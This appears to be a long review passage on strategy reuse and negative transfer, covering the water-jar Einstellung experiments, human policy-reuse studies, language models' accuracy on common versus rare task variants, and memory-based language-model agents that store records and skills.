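Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only tasks in the training mixture. The method also measures how low a task's reward is, rather than how far it falls below the best achievable reward. A task that no model of this size could solve would have a low reward and no improvement, so it would keep attracting weight, much as the unsolvable mazes did. Using regret would avoid this, but calculating regret requires the best achievable score on each task, and a poor estimate of that score made ACCEL fail with the keys and chests.

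## Laboratory studies of people who reuse strategies

Decades before researchers studied strategy reuse in simulated agents, psychologists gave people a series of similar problems and then tested them on a different kind. Many kept using the old method, although they could have found a better one.

### The water-jar experiments

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments on strategy reuse in 1942. Participants had unlimited water and three unmarked jars of known size, and had to measure out a given amount. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 2 × 3 = 100.

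Luchins and Luchins describe the classic series as five introductory problems that share the solution B − A − 2C, followed by five test problems. Four of the test problems can be solved either this way or by a much shorter method. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 2 × 3), but so does 23 − 3. The middle test problem has only a short solution. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, 14 − 8 works, while the long method gives 9.

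The *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for attitude, is the tendency to apply a practised solution to a new problem when a better one is available. In one early study, first-year college students used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems. People who skip the introductory problems mostly use the short method.

The long method still gives the right answer on most of the test problems, and only the middle problem exposes the mistake, so people who use it usually get no sign that a shorter method exists. The greedy agent in the lock-in example had the same difficulty, because its favoured policy did equally well on both task types.

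When Luchins warned participants "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Other remedies have done less well. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) tested an intervention meant to break the habit on some of the 39 people who completed a programming version of the experiment. The paper reports two people who changed to the direct method, both in the control group.

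People seem to miss new solutions partly because the old one influences how they search. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises studies in which people thought aloud or had their eye movements tracked. They kept starting with the wrong jar even while looking for another solution, and those who never found one kept looking at the parts of the problem that the old solution used.

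Using the long method is arguably not a mistake if it works and nobody asked for a shorter one. *Mind the Trap* (2012) addresses this objection by telling participants to use the simplest and shortest solution. In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) reanalysed Luchins's published data, including conditions in which he changed the number of problems, alternated between types or put people under time pressure. A model of someone who starts from prior preferences and has limited time to improve on them could explain all the effects, so sticking with the long method may be a sensible use of limited time.

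### More practice, less flexibility

Luchins claimed that one practice problem was enough to produce the effect and that more made no difference, but he gave no systematic evidence. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this claim by randomly assigning 81 students to do 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. All the students then did the same five test problems.

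| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the middle problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

On the first two test problems, Luchins was nearly right. A single practice problem cut use of the short method from 76% to 22%, which left little room for more practice to lower it. The percentages imply groups of only 9 to 21 people, so 22% is two people out of nine.

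Almost everyone who had ten or fewer practice problems solved the middle problem, compared with only 6 of the 14 people who had 40. This is negative transfer, because the people with 40 did worse than those with no practice, who nearly always solved it.

The last row resembles the delayed switch of a Bayesian agent, in which one piece of contrary evidence outweighs a weak prior but not a strong one. The comparison is clearest up to ten practice problems, because with more practice many people failed the middle problem and may never have discovered the short method. The figures in this row are also less certain than the others because they add up to 52 people, while the paper's text gives 44.

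### Choosing among old strategies on a new task

In water jar experiments, people reuse one method without much thought. In 2021, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman tested whether people also choose among several practised policies to suit a new task. Before each trial, participants saw how much each feature was worth, then made two choices in a row to reach a place with certain features. An everyday example is someone who has learned where to go when hungry and where to go when groggy, and who is now hungry, groggy and looking for fun.

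Each participant got a single test trial with new values. Participants tended to follow whichever practised policy did better under the new values, even when another route would have earned more. Generalised policy improvement predicts this behaviour if the library holds only the policies that were best in training. Someone who planned from a full map of the environment would have taken the best route, even one that had never been worth taking before, while someone who repeated rewarded choices would have ignored the new values.

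Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, repeated the test with more trials and a brain scanner. They analysed data from 38 people, who played a game about selling stolen gems. Each of four cities had fixed numbers of three kinds of gem. On each trial the player saw the price of each kind, which could be negative, and picked a city. The profit was the price of each kind times its number in that city, summed over the three kinds.

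The game had six blocks, and each went through the same stages:

1. In 32 training trials, the player met four sets of prices equally often and saw the outcome of every choice. One city was best for two of the sets and another city for the other two. The remaining two cities brought losses or little profit.
2. In another 36 trials, 20 test trials with new prices and no feedback were mixed with more training trials. One of the two formerly poor cities was now always the best choice, by 10 or 20 points.

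A planner who knew all four cities would therefore switch to the formerly poor ones, and frequent switching would have been evidence against reuse. Players switched on only about 31% of test trials. On the other 69%, they chose one of the two cities that had been best in training, compared with 50% for random choice. In 93% of these cases they picked the better of the two for the new prices, so they weren't just repeating a habit.

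The published prices and gem numbers can be used to split the players' loss into a library gap and library regret, as for any policy library. A perfect planner would average 180 points per test trial, and a player who always picked the better of the two familiar cities would average 165, so the library gap was 15 points. The players averaged 147, so their library regret was 18 points. Random choice would average about 77. Reuse therefore served the players fairly well, though Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that people might consider all four cities if more money were at stake.

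The brain data provide some support. Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a program to identify from brain activity which city a player was seeing, then applied it to the test trials. In visual areas, it gave the better familiar city an average probability of 28%, where chance was 25%. In a frontal area linked to choosing between policies, the figure was just under 26%. Players with a stronger signal in the visual areas also reused the better policy more often. The frontal signal was no longer detectable when the analysis left out trials on which players chose the better familiar city. The program also did not detect the gem numbers, which players would need to calculate a profit.

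The players may have used a simpler rule, such as finding the most valuable gem and going to the city that had been profitable in training when that gem was valuable. This rule leads to the same choice as policy reuse on three of the four test tasks. On the fourth, choices were evenly split between the reused city and the best one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues argue against the rule because the visual areas also showed signs of the less profitable familiar city, which a player following the rule would have no reason to consider.

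Players may also have avoided the poor cities because they didn't remember them well. Based on the reported shares, a player visited each poor city about three times per training block and each good city at least 20 times. Players who remembered the poor cities' gems less accurately reused old policies more. An agent could likewise avoid a policy because it models rare task types inaccurately, whatever the policy's prior.

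In Ludwig (2025), the tasks were animals with different tastes in fruit, and the positions of the fruit carried over from one animal to the next. People combined their knowledge of these positions with values they had learned separately for each animal, so they don't seem to rely on a single method of transfer.

In all these experiments, only the rewards change between tasks. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues compared changes in rewards with changes in dynamics. Their participants learned that one starting point led to $10 and another to $1, then practised only the second half of each path, where either the amounts or the connections had been swapped. Either change made the other starting point the better choice, but people switched to it more reliably when the amounts had changed. Successor features also handle changed rewards better than changed connections, although people did adapt to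 the new connections to some extent, which successor features alone would not allow.

### Frequency, recency or effort

None of these experiments shows that people favour a method because its task type was frequent. Hall-McMaster and colleagues presented all training tasks equally often. Crooks and McNeil varied how often a type occurred, but each group's practice problems were all of one type and came just before the test, so the common type was also the most recent.

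A model of animal learning that Geerts and colleagues proposed in 2024 keeps the two apart. Before the animal observes anything, the probability that it is in a known situation is proportional to

number of past encounters + a bonus if this was the latest situation,

and a small constant in place of this sum covers new situations. Suppose an animal has met situation A 19 times and then B once, and the constant is 1. Without the bonus, it expects A with a probability of 90%. With a bonus of 20, it expects B with 51% and A with 46%. In a run of water-jar problems both terms favour the same type, so the results can't show how large either is.

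Crooks and McNeil's data rule out only the simplest recency account, in which only the last problem matters. Everyone who practised had just used the long method, yet people with 40 practice problems did much worse on the middle problem than people with one. A fading memory of several recent problems could still explain most of this. If each problem counts for 80% as much as the one after it, the total reaches 67% of its maximum after five practice problems and 99% after 20, so 40 problems should have almost the same effect as 20. Success on the middle problem did fall from 75% with 20 practice problems to 43% with 40, but the groups had only 16 and 14 people, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Schmidt (2020) suggests that learning how often events go together may be no different from remembering individual experiences, in which case frequency and recency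 would be two aspects of one process.

Studying experts might help to separate the effects of frequency and recency, because a doctor who has seen a condition often over the years may not have seen it in the last few minutes. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes habits built over long expertise from those formed by repeated practice in a short time. But experts also differ from novices in what they know, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

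Reusing a method also saves the effort of searching for another. In Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, people solved puzzles under different time limits and fell back on their learned choices as time got shorter. Models of this behaviour, including the kind that Binz and Schulz apply to the water jars, usually have this form:

ln(odds of using the old method) = ln(prior odds) − β × advantage of the new method,

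where β is larger when the person has more time or attention to spend. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for the long method and the short one has an advantage of 1. With β at 1, the person uses the short method 23% of the time. Raising β to 3 increases this to 69%, but so does leaving β at 1 and lowering the prior odds to about 1.2 to 1. The choices alone can't show whether the person had a weaker habit or more time to think.

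Practice also reduces the gain from searching for a shorter method. People in the experiment by Crooks and McNeil averaged 32 seconds on their last practice problem if it was their only one, and 18 seconds if it was their 40th. The faster they became with the long method, the less time a shorter one could save them. Those who solved 40 problems may also have been tired or bored, since the problems took half an hour. In the gem game, players had only 1.5 seconds to choose once the cities appeared, which favoured considering two cities over four.

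An artificial agent may keep using an old method for entirely different reasons. The robot golfer calculates the expected result of all four clubs before every shot, so favouring a familiar club saves it no computation. The mouse ran to the corner because training for average return gave it little incentive to learn anything else. The human studies show that reuse, and the mistakes that come with it, are not confined to one algorithm. But similar mistakes are weak evidence of a similar cause, and a remedy that works for people, such as a warning, may not help an agent that can't respond to it.

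To test whether the frequency of a problem type affects which strategy people reuse, an experiment would mix two types of problem throughout practice, with shares of 95% and 5% for one group and 50% each for another. Both groups would practise both methods until they were equally quick with them, finish practice on the same few problems, and have the same time for each test problem. Any remaining difference between the groups on the rare type would be hard to attribute to recency or saved effort.

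## Tests of language models on common and rare versions of a task

Researchers can estimate how often a language model has encountered a type of task more easily than they can for a person. The model learns mainly by predicting the next word of Internet text, so researchers can count how often the task appears in a large sample of such text. They can then test the model on two versions of a task that are about equally hard, but one of which is more common.

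### Two ciphers, one of them popular

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a large set of tests on this paired design in *Embers of Autoregression*. One task is decoding a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 2, for example, turns "cat" into "ecv". People in online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. It is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2, but the decoding method is the same for both: counting back from each letter.

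McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model's accuracy would depend on three things, even if a task has only one right answer:

- *Task frequency* is how often the task appears in text.
- *Answer probability* is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text.
- *Input probability* is how likely the given text is. They expected this to matter least.

The tests vary task frequency, answer probability and input probability one at a time. To test task frequency, McCoy and colleagues encoded the same 100 ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts, so the right answers never changed. To test answer probability, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences, first by swapping in unlikely words and then by shuffling the result. To test input probability, they had the model encode sentences instead of decoding them, which made the sentence the input and the gibberish the answer.

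GPT-4, the stronger of the two models tested, behaved as predicted. Its accuracy at decoding rot-13 fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for shuffled ones, and at encoding from 21% to 11%. The table gives its accuracy on the common and rare versions of five tasks.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
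| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Convert a number | × 9/5, then + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | × 7/5, then + 31 | 0% |
| Write in a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | Pig Latin with an invented ending | 13% |

Answer probability matters because a model that can't decode the answer reliably will tend to output text that is common anyway. Suppose its decoding makes the right word four times as likely as a similar-looking one, but the other word is twenty times as common in text. By Bayes' rule, the wrong word is then five times as probable. This bias towards frequent answers would look like a bias towards frequent tasks if the rare version of a task also had rarer answers. This could happen in the conversion task because the two formulas turn the same number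 into different answers. McCoy and colleagues therefore reran it with inputs chosen so that both formulas gave the same answers, and GPT-4 scored 44% with the common formula and 0% with the rare one.

### Is the rare version harder?

A gap in accuracy is evidence for an effect of frequency only if the two versions are equally hard. Rot-13 is easier than other shifts in one respect, because 13 is half the alphabet and a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. Shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, but they are also common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 scored 82% on a shift of 1 and 76% on a shift of 3, but only 2% on a shift of 2. It is hard to think of a kind of difficulty that would affect a shift of 2 but not shifts of 1 and 3.

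GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself. Those two orders are about equally common in text, whereas alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse. Poor spelling explains little of the difficulty with the acronym task. These models process text in chunks of several letters and might be unable to identify a word's second letter, but GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

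Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, varied difficulty and frequency together. They had GPT-4 and two other models decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, for all 25 shifts. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25, presumably because moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. Counting steps in the shorter direction, a shift of 13 takes the most steps, yet accuracy jumped there, so frequency matters as well as difficulty. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

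### The gap in later models

The 2023 scores are long out of date. In 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested it on five of the paired tasks and found almost no gap between the common and rare versions. On acronyms, for example, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

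Scores close to 100% on both versions of a task can hide a difference between them, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", it did substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On the shift cipher task, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but better with 13 when the sentence was improbable.

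OpenAI reports how many *tokens*, or pieces of text, o1 produces while reasoning before it answers. The model used far more of them on the rare cipher and on second-letter acronyms than on the common versions, although its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three tasks, the token counts were almost equal. An agent may thus lose little on a rare version if it has enough time, but could still do worse under a deadline.

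*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports results for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. At its highest effort setting, it decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts, or 615 of 625 at 25 words per shift. Even if all ten errors fell on the 22 uncommon shifts, its accuracy there would still be 98%. GPT-4o, which lacks the same reasoning training, reached 79.5%. But the words were short and probable, and o1 had also shown no clear gap between common and uncommon shifts on probable text.

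No one seems to have published a rerun of the harder pairs on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether those models still show a gap. A plain shift cipher is probably too easy to reveal one now. The older results are still useful for studying what causes the gap, because a model that makes many mistakes gives researchers more errors to compare.

### Familiar problems with one change

Other tests alter a familiar problem so that its usual solution gives a wrong answer. These test for frequency bias more directly than the ciphers do, because researchers can check whether the model's errors match the answer the usual solution gives.

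*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) compares common and rare versions of a counting task using 554 pairs of images. Each pair has a normal image and an altered one with the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen vision models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions about how many of these parts there were. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse.

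The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up about a third. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

An earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), found that models were 2.12% accurate when counting the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Poor counting may explain some of these errors. In the later test, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of their counts small for this reason.

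The main results come from models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered images by only 3.8 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 were not tested with reasoning on, so the gap could be smaller for those two when they use it.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair replaces the decisive evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. Physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% valid. GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly in 54.3% of pairs, and in 51.9% of those it gave the second patient the same diagnosis. That last rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

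Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the Einstellung effect, but a model without any habit could produce similar figures. If it ignored the decisive evidence and chose at random between the two diseases, it would get the first patient right half the time, and it would then repeat that diagnosis for the second patient half the time. The test also uses cases in which the two diseases started out almost equally probable, so it doesn't compare common diagnoses with rare ones. The physicians checked the cases but did not take the test.

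In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16.2 for o3-mini and 38.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two, both reasoning models, lost the least of the six models tested. But the change also makes the questions harder, because the model has to rule out every other option instead of just recognising the right one. Bedi and colleagues have no human scores to show how much this added difficulty matters.

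*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 questions built around routine answers that some detail makes impossible. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The questions have no unaltered versions for comparison, so the models may have done badly for reasons other than habit. Kim and colleagues say they have not yet validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect.

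### Misunderstandings and sensible guesses

A model may also fail on an unusual version because it didn't understand the instructions. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 tasks under both usual and unusual rules. For example, one task used addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of 81. To check whether a model understood the unusual rule, they also asked an easier question that depends on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. A model that answers this correctly but gets the addition wrong has probably understood the rule and failed to apply it. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the unusual rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

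Human scores are a useful control because ambiguous wording would confuse people as well. People scored 97.5% on the altered images, so few of those questions can be ambiguous, but physicians scored 66% on Kim and colleagues' questions, many of which could be. Kim and colleagues defend their questions using the 20 that most physicians got wrong. They would expect a model's answers to a flawed question to vary over repeated runs, but DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of the 20 and consistently wrong on 40%. However, a mistake in the answer key would also make a model look consistently wrong.

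The model might also understand the wording but assume it is a mistake. Someone who reads that a patient has no brain could reasonably suspect a typing error and answer the question the writer seems to have meant. This can't explain the cipher results, because the instructions state the shift and include an example. For the pictures, Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, so assuming a mistake probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

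*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle changes to school-level problems and tried to improve models' performance on them with worked examples in the prompt and with a "Forced Correct" prompt, which apparently tells the model to take the problem as it stands. Both helped, but a gap of more than 30% remained between performance on the changed problems and on the originals.

The rival explanations are weakest for the ciphers and the altered images, but a hidden difference in difficulty is still a serious possibility for the medical tests.

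### Why "policy reuse" is only an interpretation

None of these tests measures whether the model has a policy for the common version of a task and runs it on the rare one. A language model has no list of policies that anyone could inspect, and an answer doesn't show which method produced it.

The errors look like reuse of a common method in some tasks but not in others. If GPT-4 had used its rot-13 method on a text with a shift of 12, every letter would have been one place off, and "well" would have come out as "vdkk". In the example that McCoy and colleagues print, it produced a fluent English sentence about an apocalypse, unrelated to the encoded one. This looks more like a failure of coverage, where the model produces probable text instead of decoding the message. Their Pig Latin example fits reuse better. They asked for a rare variant that adds "-hay" to words that start with a vowel.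 GPT-4 got "ofhay" right but wrote "inay" and "artay", with the more common ending "-ay".

Most errors on the altered images are the usual answer, but a stored fact could produce them without any stored policy. A model that has learned that rabbits have two ears can answer "two" without counting. Recognising the animal seems to contribute to the errors, because accuracy rose by 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture, rather than the name, appears to trigger the usual answer.

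The cipher tests also differ from Bayesian Policy Reuse because the instructions state the shift, so the model doesn't have to infer the task as the robot golfer does. They are closer to the maze experiments, where the mouse ran to the corner even though the cheese was in view. But the maze experimenters set the share of rare levels themselves, while McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how common each shift was from public text, which may differ from GPT-4's training data. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in their sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

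Alzahrani and colleagues come closest to testing a mechanism. They measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each part of its input. In the two models they examined, attention to the parts in question was 35% and 20% higher when the answer was right. They then increased this attention in 14 open models, trying 12 settings and keeping the best one for each model. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 3.3 points. The models therefore had some visual evidence that they weren't using, but most of the gap remained, and the experiment does not identify a stored method that the models used instead.

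## Studies of language-model agents that store experience and skills

Many agents built on language models keep something close to a policy library. They store past runs and written instructions outside the model, where a developer can read, count and delete the entries.

### Acting, storing and retrieving

The baker could keep a notebook. After each loaf, she writes down what the oven was like, what she did and how the bread turned out. In the next unfamiliar kitchen, she looks up her notes on the most similar ovens and bakes with them open on the counter. An agent with a memory goes through the same cycle:

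1. It receives a task and looks for stored entries that resemble it. Usually, a separate program turns each description into a list of numbers, and the agent picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the new task's.
2. It adds these entries to its prompt.
3. It acts until the task ends.
4. It stores the run, or a lesson from it, for later tasks.

A stored entry can be a *record* of a task and what the agent did, or a *skill*, which is a set of instructions or program code derived from earlier runs, often by the agent itself. The model's weights do not change.

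Bayesian Policy Reuse completes its library before deployment, whereas these language-model agents keep adding to theirs during deployment, and their own choices determine what they add. An agent that reuses a mediocre method from its library stores another example of that method and may never record a better one, which resembles the greedy agent's lock-in.

Near-duplicate entries can again favour common task types, even though the agent has no explicit prior. Suppose an agent retrieves four records for each task and has only one record of a rare type. Even if it ranks that record first, the other three will come from other types. For a task of a common type, all four can be relevant.

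### Following old examples, including bad ones

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this cycle with three agents. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in memory and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for storing new runs.

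| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents performed worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to *experience-following*, in which an agent's output resembles a retrieved output more closely when the two tasks are more alike. As the memory grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies them more faithfully, whether they are right or wrong. If it copies a mistake and stores the result, it can repeat the mistake on later tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call *error propagation*.

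They tested this on the driving agent by replacing the paths in the retrieved records with correct ones. The real agent fell further and further behind this corrected version when it stored every run or only the runs a language model approved. When it stored only runs that matched the correct answer, it gradually caught up.

The strict check stands in for a human reviewer who examines every run. Few deployed agents will have such a reviewer, so the third row of the table is a better guide to what an unsupervised agent can achieve. The results in that row vary by task, with the health-records agent improving greatly and the driving agent doing worse than with its original records.

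### Deleting what no recent task has used

Some records resemble a new task but don't help with it. Xiong and colleagues call using such records *misaligned experience replay*, and delete a record if the agent has retrieved it about five or more times with poor results on average. Under a second rule, they delete records that the agent has seldom retrieved lately. The health-records agent loses any record it hasn't used in 200 tasks, and the other two agents lose any they have used at most once in 300 tasks. The table gives the results with the strict check and, in brackets, the number of records left at the end.

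| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| Little recent use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Both rules | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Under the printed formula for the last row, the agents delete a record only if it meets both conditions. That would leave more records than either rule alone, but the table shows fewer, so the agents probably deleted records that met at least one condition.

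Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents, but the method depends on checking those results reliably. When a language model judged them instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Deleting records based on recent use removed 60% to 83% of them and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, but it could remove the records that rare tasks need. Suppose tasks retrieve only records of their own type. The health-records agent would then delete every record of a type that did not appear in a period of 200 tasks. For a type that makes up 1% of tasks, the chance of this is 13% in one period and 76% at least once in ten periods. For a type that makes up 0.1% of tasks, it is 82% in a single period.

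Xiong and colleagues don't measure this, because they report only averages over all tasks. If accuracy on a type that makes up 1% of tasks fell from 39% to zero, the overall average would fall by 0.4 points. They also test a change in the task distribution by sorting the tasks into three clusters and presenting one cluster after another, and the agents handled the change well. But each cluster is common while it lasts and never comes back, so the agents never need a record they deleted for lack of use.

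The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists several systems that delete memories based on how often or how recently they were used. It cautions, without measuring the effect, that such rules may delete knowledge an agent rarely needs but can't do without. It adds that many systems avoid deletion when storage is cheap.

*Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) points out that an agent knows its task when it retrieves entries, but has to delete entries before it knows which tasks will need them. In the paper's tests, agents that dropped or summarised the oldest text lost details they needed later. A small learned program that kept selected passages word for word did better, and solved 14 tasks that no other method solved. A program that learns from past tasks what to keep could still undervalue information that rare tasks need.

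### Rules that regenerate their own errors

Deleting a bad entry may not be enough if the agent writes its own rules. Suppose the baker concludes from one pale loaf that gas ovens need an extra 20 minutes. She then bakes longer in every gas oven, and her notes fill with records of long baking times that produced edible bread. If she deletes the rule and draws new lessons from those notes, she may well write the same rule again.

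Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. A faulty rule shapes how the agent acts, the agent stores the resulting runs, and a new rule derived from those runs contains the old error. Their alternative keeps the runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent does the following:

1. It looks at up to ten similar past attempts to see which way of using experience worked best.
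2. It then retrieves about five runs. It either reads them as they are, extracts useful actions from successful runs, draws up a plan from successful runs, or writes warnings based on failed ones.
3. It uses this guidance for the current task, then discards it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models for each. After ten rounds of practice, its average success rate on new tasks was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only runs, 49.0% for those that stored only rules, and 49.3% for those that stored both. The method averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 to 10.2 for the other designs, even though it wrote new guidance each time.

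These agents also differ in how they use their runs. A more direct comparison changes only whether the agent stores its guidance after using it:

| Model and benchmark | Success if discarded | Success if stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

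Storing guidance lowered success in all four cases, and by much more for Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 select good skills, which they added permanently to the agent that normally stores none. That agent's success at shopping fell from 56% to 44%.

The evidence that error reproduction causes the decline is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success, then checked whether rules derived from runs that used flagged rules were more likely to be flagged too. Such rules were flagged more often in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But the flagged rules may be ones that agents retrieve on harder tasks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the association doesn't establish a cause. The design also doesn't completely remove the feedback, since the stored runs still reflect earlier guidance.

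### When memory breaks what already worked

Stored lessons did much better in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study that removed the loop. The researchers built the memory once, from runs the agent made without any memory, and then froze it. With up to three written lessons per run, the agent's average score over eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 to 87.0. This fits the idea that the problem arises when an agent learns from runs that its own rules have shaped, but the study also used a different model and mostly different tasks from those of Wang and colleagues.

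Memory can raise an agent's average score and still cause negative transfer on some tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent with memory fails tasks that it usually solves without memory. As a baseline, an agent that reruns those tasks without memory fails 9.7% of them by chance. Three existing memory methods had failure rates close to 9.7% or higher. With the written lessons alone, the rate was 6.5%.

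To find out why memory causes failures, they collected 355 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 52% of the failures to an entry that the agent had followed:

- In 70 runs the entry was wrong.
- In 45 runs the agent misused a valid entry.
- In 41 runs the agent applied a valid entry to a task it didn't fit.
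- In 28 runs the agent overlooked a better entry.

The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory. Cases where an agent treated a new task as an old type would most likely be among the 41 misapplied entries, about 12% of the total, but Lee and colleagues don't report whether those entries came from common types.

To fix this, they link each lesson to the run it came from. The agent checks the run when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. This raised the average score to 90.2 and lowered the failure rate to 4.5%. Lee and colleagues keep the lessons and Wang and colleagues do not, but both keep the original runs so that an agent can correct a hasty conclusion.

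### How well skills transfer to other tasks

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest controlled test of transfer between tasks. Eleven models worked through a series of tasks involving phone and web apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent wrote a skill after each whole task, while another divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each one. The agents stored skills as text or program code. The table gives average success in percent.

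| Agent | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

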